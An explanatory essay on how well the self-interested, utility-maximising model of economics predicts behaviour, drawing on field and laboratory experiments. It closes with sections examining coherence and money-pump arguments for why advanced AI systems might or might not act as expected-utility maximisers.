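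However, Metcalf and colleagues recruited their subjects through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and none of them had a real child waiting or a real teacher to face. People may also be bad at predicting how a fine would change their feelings, since most of us would have guessed that the fine in Haifa would work. The survey gives some reason to doubt that the effect is general, but it doesn't show that the Haifa counts misrepresent how parents there behaved.

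Lateness also fell, unlike in Haifa, when a French city fined late parents in its day-care centres. The city had consulted parents beforehand and explained that lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Both explanations of the Haifa result can account for the difference, so the comparison doesn't favour either one. The French parents had been reminded why they should feel guilty, and they also knew that something worse than a fine could happen.

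Rewards for giving blood are another counterexample, at least to the claim that payments usually do harm. In a 2013 review, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of the 19 rewards tested in real donation settings increased donations. But an increase doesn't prove separability, because a gift card might bring in twelve new donors while making two existing ones feel less generous and stay away. The blood bank would see only the net gain of ten.

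Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that crowding out was common, though incentives sometimes strengthened moral motives instead. They also distinguished the effect of having any incentive from the effect of its size. An economist therefore can't assume that dm/dp is zero, or even that it is negative. Its value depends on what people take the incentive to mean, which economists have to find out in each case.

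### The late parent's utility function

Crowding out shows that motives do not simply add together, but some utility function may still fit people's choices. Suppose the mother with 12 shekels to gain came on time when lateness was free, came late when it cost 10, and kept coming late after the fine ended. No utility function over only her money and time fits all three choices, because she had the same two options before and after the fine but chose differently.

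A fuller description removes the conflict. If she was only learning about the manager, she revised her estimate of the chance of expulsion, but her utilities never changed and she maximised expected utility throughout. If the fine removed her guilt, the economist has to include guilt in the outcomes. Coming on time then has a utility of 0, coming late as a favour 12 − 15 = −3, coming late and paying 12 − 10 = 2, and coming late with neither guilt nor a fine 12. She chooses the option with the higher utility each time.

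Like any redescription, this one fits her past choices too easily if the economist adds the guilt only after seeing what she did. To predict how she will respond to the next fine, he needs to know how it will affect her guilt. He can't learn this by studying her responses to money and to guilt separately.

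## When does the self-interested model predict well, and when does it mislead?

The self-interested model predicts best when people compete to trade something whose quality is fixed in advance, and worst when they can reward or punish each other after seeing what the others did. The same people may look selfish in one setting and generous in another, so a forecaster often learns more from the rules they face than from a general view of human nature.

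### Judging a theory by its predictions

Economists who defend unrealistic assumptions usually appeal to Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. His first example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body that falls for *t* seconds covers:

distance in feet = 16 × *t*²

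In a vacuum, a ball dropped from a roof 144 feet up would land after three seconds. Air pressure at ground level is about 15 pounds per square inch, which is far from a vacuum. A compact ball lands almost exactly on time anyway, but a feather doesn't. Friedman thought it was foolish to ask whether 15 pounds is close enough to zero without saying what is falling and how accurate the prediction has to be.

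The formula assumes a vacuum, and a ball dropped from 30,000 feet starts in much thinner air than one dropped from the roof. The formula still predicts the higher drop less accurately, because the ball falls long enough for air resistance to stop it accelerating. A more realistic assumption therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

Friedman reasoned about businesses in the same way. We could probably predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots weren't roughly the shots that the mathematics would produce. Similarly, a firm that sets its prices by habit will prosper if the habit happens to bring in nearly the highest possible returns. Otherwise it will shrink, unless outsiders keep it going.

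This argument works better for firms than for people, since generosity doesn't put people out of business. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) wrote that they knew of no study showing that people who violate the consistency axioms earn less, die younger or are less happy. The economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues later reported, in 2014, that Dutch households whose members chose more consistently in an experiment also tended to be wealthier. But this evidence about consistency gives no reason to think that selfish people do better than generous ones.

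Friedman also held that a theory is incomplete until it specifies the circumstances in which it works. His critics often overlook this, and so do economists who cite him to defend an assumption without saying where they expect it to hold. In Friedman's sense, "Buyers in a crowded market behave as if they were selfish" is closer to a testable theory than "People behave as if they were selfish", which doesn't specify any circumstances.

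### Right for the wrong reasons

Lehtinen writes in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics* that most philosophers of economics have nonetheless abandoned Friedman's view. Hausman illustrates one reason with an analogy. A car's owner needn't know much about the engine while it runs smoothly, but may have to look under the bonnet when it doesn't. Likewise, an economist whose predictions start to fail needs to know which assumptions are responsible, and he can't learn that from past successes.

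Berg and Gigerenzer give an example of how this could happen. People looking for a house often rule out anything below a certain size, say 2,000 square feet, before they compare the rest. In a standard utility function, a low enough price can make up for any lack of space. If small houses in a town have never been especially cheap, both models may fit every past sale. But suppose a builder starts selling 1,900-square-foot houses at half the usual price. The utility function may predict a rush of buyers, while the cut-off rule predicts that many people won't consider them.

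They make the same complaint about models that were supposed to be more realistic than economic man, including Fehr and Schmidt's formula for people who dislike inequality. They doubt that anyone in an ultimatum game adds up the value of the money, the pain of being behind and the discomfort of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt could reply that they never claimed people do this, but then their model would also be an as-if model and would need successful predictions to support it.

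A model that fits past choices well can still predict new ones badly. Prospect theory, an influential model of how people choose between gambles, has five adjustable numbers. Berg and Gigerenzer report that with the best-fitting numbers it matched the majority's choice in 99 of 100 pairs of gambles. With numbers taken from an earlier experiment, it matched only 75%. A simple rule with no adjustable numbers, which looks first at the worst each gamble could pay, matched 85%. Gigerenzer helped invent that rule, and other researchers have since found gambles on which it does badly. Still, the fall from 99% to 75% is a good reason to distrust any model whose supporters report only how well it fits.

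### Nine buyers and one seller

In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues reported two kinds of experiment run in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In one, people played the ultimatum game for ten rounds against changing opponents. In the other, a market, nine buyers each made an offer for an object that was worth the same amount to every buyer and nothing to the seller, who could accept or reject the highest offer.

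The self-interested prediction failed in the ultimatum games in all four cities. The most common offer in the last round was half the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, and somewhat less in Tokyo and Jerusalem. Costa-Gomes and Zauner reanalysed these games in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States* and found that, on average, responders in every country put a negative value on the proposer's earnings. In the markets, however, buyers in every city bid against each other until the seller got practically everything, which took only a few rounds.

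Fehr and Schmidt's model explains the market result without assuming that any of the buyers was selfish. When there are more than two players, the formula averages the gaps between a person and each of the others. Suppose the object is worth £10 and the highest offer so far is £6. A buyer who loses gets nothing. He ends up £6 behind the seller and £4 behind the winning buyer, or £10 behind in total. If a pound of disadvantage bothers him as much as losing a pound (*a* = 1), his utility is:

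0 − 10/9 = −1.11

If he raises the offer by a penny, he wins and keeps almost £4. He is then about £2 behind the seller and £4 ahead of each of the eight other buyers. Suppose being ahead bothers him half as much as being behind (*b* = 0.5). Ignoring the penny, his utility is:

4 − 2/9 − 0.5 × 32/9 = 2

So he raises the offer, as would any of the others. At £9 a winner keeps only £1 and is £8 behind the seller, so his utility is 1 − 8/9 − 0.5 × 8/9 = −0.33. He dislikes this outcome, but losing would be worse, at −1.11.

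The loser's utility is the same at every price because the seller and the winner always share £10 between them. So a buyer who holds back out of fairness lets someone else win without making the result any fairer to himself. This argument works at any price below £10, however large *a* is, as long as *b* is less than 1. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer also takes away the proposer's money, but a buyer in this market can't do the same unless all the other buyers hold back with him.

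Roth's market was typical. According to *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998), competitive experimental markets usually reach the predicted price within a few periods, even when one side gets all the gains.

### Traders with no intelligence

Vernon Smith, who later shared a Nobel prize for his experiments, had been running markets with students since the 1950s. He mostly used the double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and two people trade when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer had a card showing what the good was worth to her, and each seller had one showing what it would cost him to supply.

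Suppose that four buyers value the good at £10, £8, £6 and £4, and four sellers have costs of £3, £5, £7 and £9. At £6.50, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Economists therefore predict two trades at a price between £6 and £7. The total gain is (10 − 3) + (8 − 5) = £10, the most these traders could achieve. Smith's students saw only their own cards, but within a few periods they were typically trading close to the predicted price.

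The students' results don't necessarily show that they were good at pursuing their own interests. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. The programs didn't learn or try to make a profit, yet they achieved close to 100% of the possible gains.

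The example shows roughly why. The £10 buyer can make higher random bids than the others, and the £3 seller can make lower offers, so these two are the most likely to trade. Mistakes also tend to lose little of the possible gain. Suppose the £6 buyer trades with the £5 seller. If the £10 buyer then trades with the £3 seller, and the £8 buyer with the £7 seller, the total gain is 1 + 7 + 1 = £9, or 90% of the maximum. In the worst outcome, every buyer trades with a seller whose cost is £1 below the buyer's value, for a total gain of £4. But the £10 buyer would trade with the £9 seller only if all the sellers with lower costs were asking for more than the £9 seller, which seldom happens with random offers.

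Gode and Sunder concluded that the structure of the auction produces most of its efficiency, whatever the traders' motives. This goes a little too far, because a trader who never pays more for something than it is worth to her already has a minimal kind of self-interest. A real budget limits how much a person can spend, but the rules of most markets don't stop her from paying £12 for something worth £10 to her. Random traders' prices also vary much more than people's do, so we can learn something about the traders from prices that we can't learn from efficiency.

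A later experiment on price ceilings shows where the standard theory fails. If the predicted price is between £6 and £7, a law against charging more than £8 should make no difference. In laboratory markets, such laws do make a difference. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) found that random traders account for many but not all of the effects. Without a ceiling, random traders would sometimes agree on £9, so a ceiling of £8 lowers the average price. An economist could not have foreseen this just from knowing that the theory had predicted the original price correctly.

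Selfish, fair-minded and nearly mindless traders can all produce much the same result in a market, so correctly predicting that result is weak evidence about which kind produced it.

### How a few people can change what everyone does

In a 2006 article in *Science*, the economists Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr argued that whether the self-interested version of economic man dominates a group's behaviour depends less on how many people are selfish than on whether the selfish people give the others a reason to act selfishly, or the others give them a reason to act unselfishly.

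Suppose two strangers each own an object worth £10 to its owner and £30 to the other person. Each can send it or keep it. Suppose also that 60% of people are fair-minded, 40% are selfish, and nobody can tell which is which. A fair-minded person who sends her object and gets nothing back feels £16 worse off for having been cheated. If she keeps hers and receives the other person's, she feels £16 worth of guilt.

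| What happens | Value to a selfish person | Value to a fair-minded person |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | £30 | £30 |
| Only the other person sends | £40 | £24 |
| Neither sends | £10 | £10 |
| Only this person sends | £0 | −£16 |

If they decide at the same time, a selfish person always keeps his object. Even if a fair-minded person expects every other fair-minded person to send, sending is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−16) = £11.60 to her and keeping is worth 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 10 = £18.40, so she keeps hers too. Nobody sends anything, and an observer might conclude that everyone is selfish when most of them aren't.

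If one person decides first while the other watches, a fair-minded second person who has received something sends hers in return, because £30 is better than £24. A selfish first person therefore expects 0.6 × £30 = £18 from sending and only £10 from keeping, so he sends. He would still send if only 40% of people were fair-minded, because he would expect £12. In that case, a fair-minded person wouldn't send first because, unlike him, she minds being cheated.

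Punishment can also let a minority change what everyone does. Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this in public good games, including an experiment they published in 2002. Four players each received 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token she gave, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone gave everything, each player ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player who kept his 20 while the other three gave theirs ended up with 20 + 24 = 44.

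In some rounds, players could then see what the others had given and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. If one angry player spends 5 tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider's total falls from 44 tokens to 29, and he would have done better to contribute. So a selfish player may give everything if he thinks even one of the other three is likely to punish him like this.

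A purely selfish player would never pay to punish someone unless it benefited her later. Fehr and Gächter ruled out that benefit by changing the groups every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. More than four-fifths of the players still punished someone at least once. In most cases, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish each other and fell when they couldn't.

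An economist who assumes self-interest would be roughly right about the last rounds without punishment but badly wrong about the rounds with it.

### What a forecaster can check

Competition makes the self-interested model more accurate only if the bargain settles everything that matters. In 1993 Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl reported a laboratory labour market in which workers outnumbered jobs, so competition should have pushed wages down to the minimum. But workers chose how hard to work after accepting a wage, and on average they worked harder when they were paid more. Employers offered well above the minimum, even though plenty of workers would have accepted less. So a forecaster should ask whether one side can still respond after the price is agreed. A builder who has been bargained down can do a worse job, for example, whereas a bag of sugar is the same whatever the buyer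 pays.

Higher stakes did not make people more selfish in the Indonesian ultimatum games, but the high offers there left responders with little to reject. Steffen Andersen and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in Indian villages that used even larger sums and produced many low offers. They reported in 2011 that rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. Fehr and Schmidt's simple formula does not predict this effect because its threshold for rejection is a share of the money. According to the formula, someone who turns down £2 out of £10 will also turn down £2,000 out of £10,000.

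Repetition corrects some departures from the model better than others. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everybody reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all pick 0. In practice the first-round average is often about 35, and it falls in later rounds as the results show people that they misjudged the other players. Responders in Roth's ultimatum games kept refusing low offers through ten rounds of feedback, because their refusals weren't mistakes. Playing repeatedly with the same partner can even make selfish people more cooperative, since they have a reputation to protect.

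Where people can punish each other, a forecaster also needs to know whom they will punish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the public good game in sixteen cities and reported in 2008 that players in some cities often punished people who had given more than the punishers themselves. Punishment raised cooperation much less in those cities. A forecast based only on the results from Swiss students would have overestimated its effect in Athens or Muscat.

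This is part of a wider problem of how closely a new case resembles the ones in which economists tested the model. Friedman thought that success in one field gives us some extra confidence in another, but how much is hard to say because it depends on how closely related the two are. In his example, an economist assumes that firms will seek higher returns by any means, including monopoly. He may then correctly predict that firms in certain industries will all calculate delivery charges as if their goods came from the same town. It doesn't follow that he can predict whether a court will find letters and memos proving that they conspired.

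## Why might an advanced AI behave like a utility maximiser?

An advanced AI might behave like a utility maximiser because inconsistent preferences can waste money, time or anything else it wants, which gives its developers, and perhaps the system itself, a reason to remove them. Very capable systems are therefore fairly likely to avoid obvious and wasteful inconsistencies. This doesn't show that they will satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory. Even if they did, nobody could predict much from that without knowing something about what they wanted.

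### From wasted resources to expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known early version of the argument. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would come close to the rational behaviour of economic theory, unless someone deliberately prevented it. In a talk about the same paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles, using up time and energy, and never improve his situation by his own standards.

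Markets and natural selection act only against inconsistencies that a competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code would look for every weakness that an opponent could ever exploit and would want to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He concluded that, in the limit, it would behave as a maximiser of expected utility.

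Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He applied it to beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a woman thinks that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. A trader asks for one apple and promises her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. She values this offer at:

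0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples

So she accepts, and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

Inconsistency can also be wasteful when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $900,000 for a treatment that saves one life and turns down another that would have saved three for the same money. He could have saved two more people by moving the money. If no such rearrangement would help, his choices look roughly as if he put a single price on every life, even if he never thinks that way. But the argument depends on the goal Yudkowsky has assumed. An administrator who cared more about children than pensioners might have good reason to choose the treatment that saves fewer people.

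### A money pump, trade by trade

It may seem unlikely that anyone would have circular preferences, but the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues described a fairly natural case in 1955. A man is considering three university posts:

- A: full professor, paid $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, paid $5,500
- C: assistant professor, paid $6,000

He prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than rank. In a version of the story in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a corrupt dean exploits these preferences. Suppose the man holds contract A and the dean charges $1 for each exchange.

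| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

Each time, he values the contract he receives at over $1 more than the one he gives up, so he agrees to every trade. He ends up with the contract he started with and $3 less. If he began with $100 and never learned, he would have $1 left after 33 rounds.

A man who knew all three offers in advance could avoid this loss. He would see that accepting B in the second trade would lead him back to A, which he likes less than C. So he would make the first trade, refuse the second and keep C, having paid $1 for something he wanted.

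But the dean can also exploit someone who plans ahead. He announces that the man can pay $1 now to keep A for good. If the man refuses, the dean will offer him B in place of A, and if he refuses that too, C in place of A. The man works backwards. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing B would leave him with C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay would leave him with B, and he would rather have A and be $1 poorer. So he pays for a contract he already holds and could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

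This gives him a reason to get rid of the cycle, but no reason to change one preference rather than another. He could rank the three posts in six orders without ties, and any of them would protect him.

### Can every axiom be defended this way?

Bales breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that anyone who violates one of the four axioms can be led into a sure loss. The second is that advanced AI will avoid such losses. The third is that knowing an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three, but thinks weaker versions may hold.

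The man with three contracts violates transitivity. Yudkowsky describes a money pump for someone who violates independence, using a version of the Allais case. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a woman with these preferences will play only if she wins a coin toss, and a switch determines which option she gets if she plays. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, this setting gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to switch to the gamble, which gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. If she wins the toss, she now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she loses one penny if she doesn't get to play and two if she does.

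She could avoid the loss by deciding before the toss to move the switch once and leave it there. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post from March 2026, defends the view that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable. Critics of such plans object that, after the toss, she would have to act against her preference for the certain million. Defenders reply that she only cared about the gamble as a whole, including the chance that the coin would cancel it. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to the plan is rational, but a forecaster only needs to know whether an AI could do it, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't.

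Bales thinks continuity is the axiom that clearly lacks a money pump. The closest thing to one involves an agent who would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid any smaller risk of it. This looks odd, but she gets something she wants for her penny, so it isn't a certain loss. An AI built to reduce suffering might behave this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might try to exploit it by asking for £100 and promising infinite benefits in return. But the AI would have to compare this offer with other uses of the £100, which could do more good, especially as the swindler is probably lying.

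A modeller could assume continuity anyway because it makes the mathematics easier, an option Bales takes seriously. But the axiom would then be an idealisation, and the threat of exploitation would no longer support it.

### An agent that cannot rank everything

The doctor who could not choose between a clinic and a laboratory could lose £100 a year by swapping jobs and then swapping back, but she could avoid this by remembering what she had turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) turns this into a general objection to the argument.

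In his example, a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, even when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Like the doctor, she might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she ranks below something she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone. The rule doesn't leave her with something she likes less here, since she never preferred the egg to the album.

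Thornley also proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows every offer in advance, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X and later has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because she prefers X to it. This forces her to act against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then she also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

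Thornley therefore denies that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk a pointless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complains that critics wrongly treat this theorem as the main one in the debate, and Yudkowsky himself relied more on the complete class theorem. That theorem does establish which policies avoid pointless losses, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness.

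Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is to predict an AI's behaviour rather than discover how it decides. He doesn't develop the point. One possible reason is that an agent who follows Thornley's rule acts more and more like one with a complete ranking. For example, once the woman has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, she treats the album as if it were better than the egg. But her lack of a ranking shows in her earlier behaviour, since an extra dollar made no difference to her choice. So the distinction between behaviour and decision-making doesn't fully answer Thornley.

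Thornley's assumption that the agent knows every offer in advance is a bigger problem. Suppose the album burns after the swap and someone then offers the woman the egg alone. The rule tells her not to take it, because she once turned down the egg and a dollar. It also tells her not to refuse it, because she ranks having nothing below the egg and a dollar. Thornley could fairly blame her loss on ignorance of the future, not on her preferences. But an AI working outside a laboratory would often be ignorant in this way, so it would need a more flexible rule.

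### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and they will probably abandon the worse ones. They may also use AI to improve later systems. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts this argument but doubts that the work will remove every inconsistency.

He points out that companies also face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. For example, a board of three directors could vote for plan X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

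| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director is consistent. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X. An outsider who controlled the agenda could charge the board for each change of plan, as the dean did. A chairman could also get any result he liked by choosing which two plans the board compared first. If the board starts with X and Y, X wins but then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, X is the final winner, and if it starts with Z and X, Y is.

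Companies survive this, so either it seldom costs them much or voting has advantages that outweigh the cost. A board can also refuse to reopen a settled question, which protects it in much the same way as Thornley's rule. But companies mostly compete with other companies that have similar weaknesses. An AI might face more patient opponents, and Bales notes that some might be able to read its code.

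Greater intelligence may not bring an agent closer to satisfying the axioms either. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying them, while people violate them in various ways. One possible reason is that people notice more differences between their options. A pigeon choosing between two piles of grain has fewer features to compare, and so fewer ways to be inconsistent, than a professor weighing rank against salary. Bales offers this only as a reason for doubt, since intelligence also helps people notice their mistakes.

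Circular preferences can waste resources even without an opponent, but Bales thinks this is a reason to remove only those that ordinary events would expose. Removing the others helps only if somebody would otherwise exploit them. An opponent has to know about a preference, want to exploit it, and be able to offer the right trades. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, the opponent needs access to the mineral. The opponent may find it easier to lie, make threats or use better information about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an AI against any of these.

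Small inconsistencies may also cost little even when an opponent exploits them fully. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a formula for a system that makes predictions. Suppose a forecasting program puts the chance of rain at 60%. It expects some news tomorrow, and when it averages the forecasts it would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely it thinks that news is, it gets only 50%. The difference, *D*, is 0.1. Under the paper's betting rules, the largest share of the program's wealth that an opponent can be certain of taking is:

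*D* / (1 + *D*) = 0.1 / 1.1 = 9%

If *D* were 0.01, the share would be about 1%. So a developer who has removed the large inconsistencies may have little reason to look for the rest. The result applies only to consistency, and a perfectly consistent program could still be wrong about the weather.

The effort of making a system consistent could instead go into teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. Consistency also takes a lot of computing. A system that tracks just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states of the world to consider. Omohundro later gave this point more weight, writing in the slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011) that full rationality takes too many resources, so real systems often have to be irrational, though "not arbitrarily irrational".

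An AI with circular preferences may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor would have to lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, for example, it will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete consistency probably outweigh its benefits. Nobody has measured either for a very advanced system, so this is a judgement. But he needs to show only that some inconsistencies do too little harm to be worth removing, which seems likely.

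### What would we learn from the conclusion?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can describe outcomes however we like, as with the shopper whose tea counted as a different good each week. Bales makes the same point about an agent who pays to make a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with. She may have wanted each thing at the time she got it.

This is a problem for the whole argument. If outcomes include the time, behaviour like the professor's no longer shows that an agent is inconsistent, and any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. If outcomes are only contracts and money, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility does rule out some behaviour, but it might not be true of an AI. Yudkowsky avoids the first problem by specifying what the agent wants in each example, such as more apples or more lives saved. His argument therefore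 depends on already knowing something about the agent's goals.

Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. A household robot that goes to the left-hand cupboard may want tea and believe the tea is there, or want coffee and believe the coffee is there. Without further assumptions, nobody can work out both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians.

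### The weaker claims that remain

Bales suggests that an advanced AI may only approximate a maximiser, and only in some situations. It may be most consistent in situations like those in its training, or where people are most likely to exploit it. Someone who deals with it every day might then find expected utility theory a good guide to its behaviour, even though the system would be inconsistent in cases nobody has tested.

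How useful an approximation is depends on what kind of mistakes the system makes. A common model of imperfect choice assumes random errors. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to:

exp(*β* × expected utility of the option)

The number *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When *β* is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time if *β* is 1 and 95% of the time if *β* is 3. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's mistakes are often systematic, not random. The same could be true of an AI. If it always overestimated small risks, for example, averaging over many choices would not remove the error.

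A still weaker claim is that exploitability pushes systems towards consistency, but not necessarily all the way. Katja Grace argued in 2021 that these arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Even the man with circular preferences would rather hold contract A with $100 than contract A with $97, so his own preferences give him a reason to change. Levine describes a similar pressure from competition, which may favour systems that don't waste resources. He adds that developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which gives their actions numerical scores. But he warns that an agent trained to score highly often doesn't pursue the score itself, particularly in situations unlike its training.

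A simple utility function may also be an observer's best guide to an AI's behaviour when the AI understands the task better than the observer does. A poor chess player can't predict a much better player's exact moves, but he can expect them to help her win. She makes mistakes too, but he can't see them. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if an AI's inconsistencies are too subtle for us to notice, we may as well treat it as consistent. This justifies the model only where the AI is more capable than the observer and the observer is right about its goal.

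### The best program for a given machine

Long before this debate, computer scientists tried to define a rational agent in a way that accounts for the time it spends thinking. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can't exist in any complicated setting, because working out what to do takes time. A program could instead take as long as it needs to find the right action, but in chess that might be 10⁵⁰ times too long. It could also calculate how much thinking to do for each decision, but that calculation takes time too, and may be harder than the decision itself.

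Their solution is to ask which program is best for a particular machine, not which action is best. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the *l* that maximises:

*V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where *V* is the expected score when machine *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. Only programs that *M* can actually run are included.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their method with automated mail sorting. Suppose one letter arrives each second for 100 seconds, and the machine loses any letter it isn't ready for. A careful program takes two seconds per letter and sorts 98% of them correctly. A quick program takes one second and gets 90% right. The careful program handles 50 letters and sorts 49 correctly, while the quick one handles all 100 and sorts 90 correctly. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program can also handle every letter, and it sorts 98 correctly, compared with 90 for the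 quick one.

Bounded optimality de-idealises the original model by putting back the limits on time and computing power that it left out. It keeps maximising but applies it to the choice of program. The best program may therefore make some choices that no single utility function fits, if a more consistent program would take too long.

Limited memory can completely change a prediction. Suppose two players play exactly 100 rounds of a game. In each round, either player can gain by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Perfectly rational players cheat in the last round because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first. In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that players with limited memory can sustain almost complete cooperation. In the simplest case, they can't count to 100, so they can't tell which round is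 last. A forecaster who assumed unlimited memory would predict constant cheating and could be wrong about nearly every round.

Bounded optimality doesn't predict what an actual AI will do, though. It requires a known machine, environment and score, and training may not find the best program. Russell and Subramanian proposed it mainly as a goal for designers.

### Other ways to describe an AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be rational. They propose tool-like systems with "locally coherent" preferences, which no single utility function represents. An AI office assistant might have consistent preferences among translations and among meeting times, but no preference about whether a better translation is worth a worse meeting time.

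In the hospital administrator's case, this could become wasteful if translation and scheduling share a fixed amount of computing time. Without a consistent rate of exchange between the two tasks, the assistant may spend time on one that would have done more good on the other. A developer could avoid this trade-off by giving each task its own allowance. This might lose some efficiency, but it would keep the system's aims separate.

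For modelling people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving each option a range of values. An agent could then prefer one option to another only if the first option's whole range is above the second's. An option worth between 6 and 8 would beat one worth between 3 and 5, but the agent would have no preference between ranges of 3 to 5 and 4 to 6. This could describe Thornley's woman with the egg and the album, because adding a dollar raises the egg's range only slightly, so the two ranges still overlap.

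They also propose studying an AI through its internal workings, or through the economic and evolutionary pressures on it. An engineer might learn more from how a system stores its plans than from trying to fit a utility function to its choices.

Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience, which treats an agent as predicting its surroundings and acting to make its predictions come true. Its goal is a set of probabilities, *g*, for the observations it wants. The surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*), so unwanted observations are more surprising. Suppose a creature's goal gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Using natural logarithms, warmth has a surprise of 0.11 and cold 2.30. If a coat gives the creature a 95% chance of being warm, and going without gives it 40%, then:

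Expected surprise with the coat = 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22

Expected surprise without it = 0.40 × 0.11 + 0.60 × 2.30 = 1.42

So the agent puts on the coat. So far, the model is expected utility theory in another form, with log *g*(*x*) as the utility of each observation. But the agent also values information directly. If two actions would leave it equally warm, it chooses the one that will teach it more about its surroundings. An ordinary utility maximiser wants information only when it might help with a later decision, unless its utility function includes learning for its own sake.

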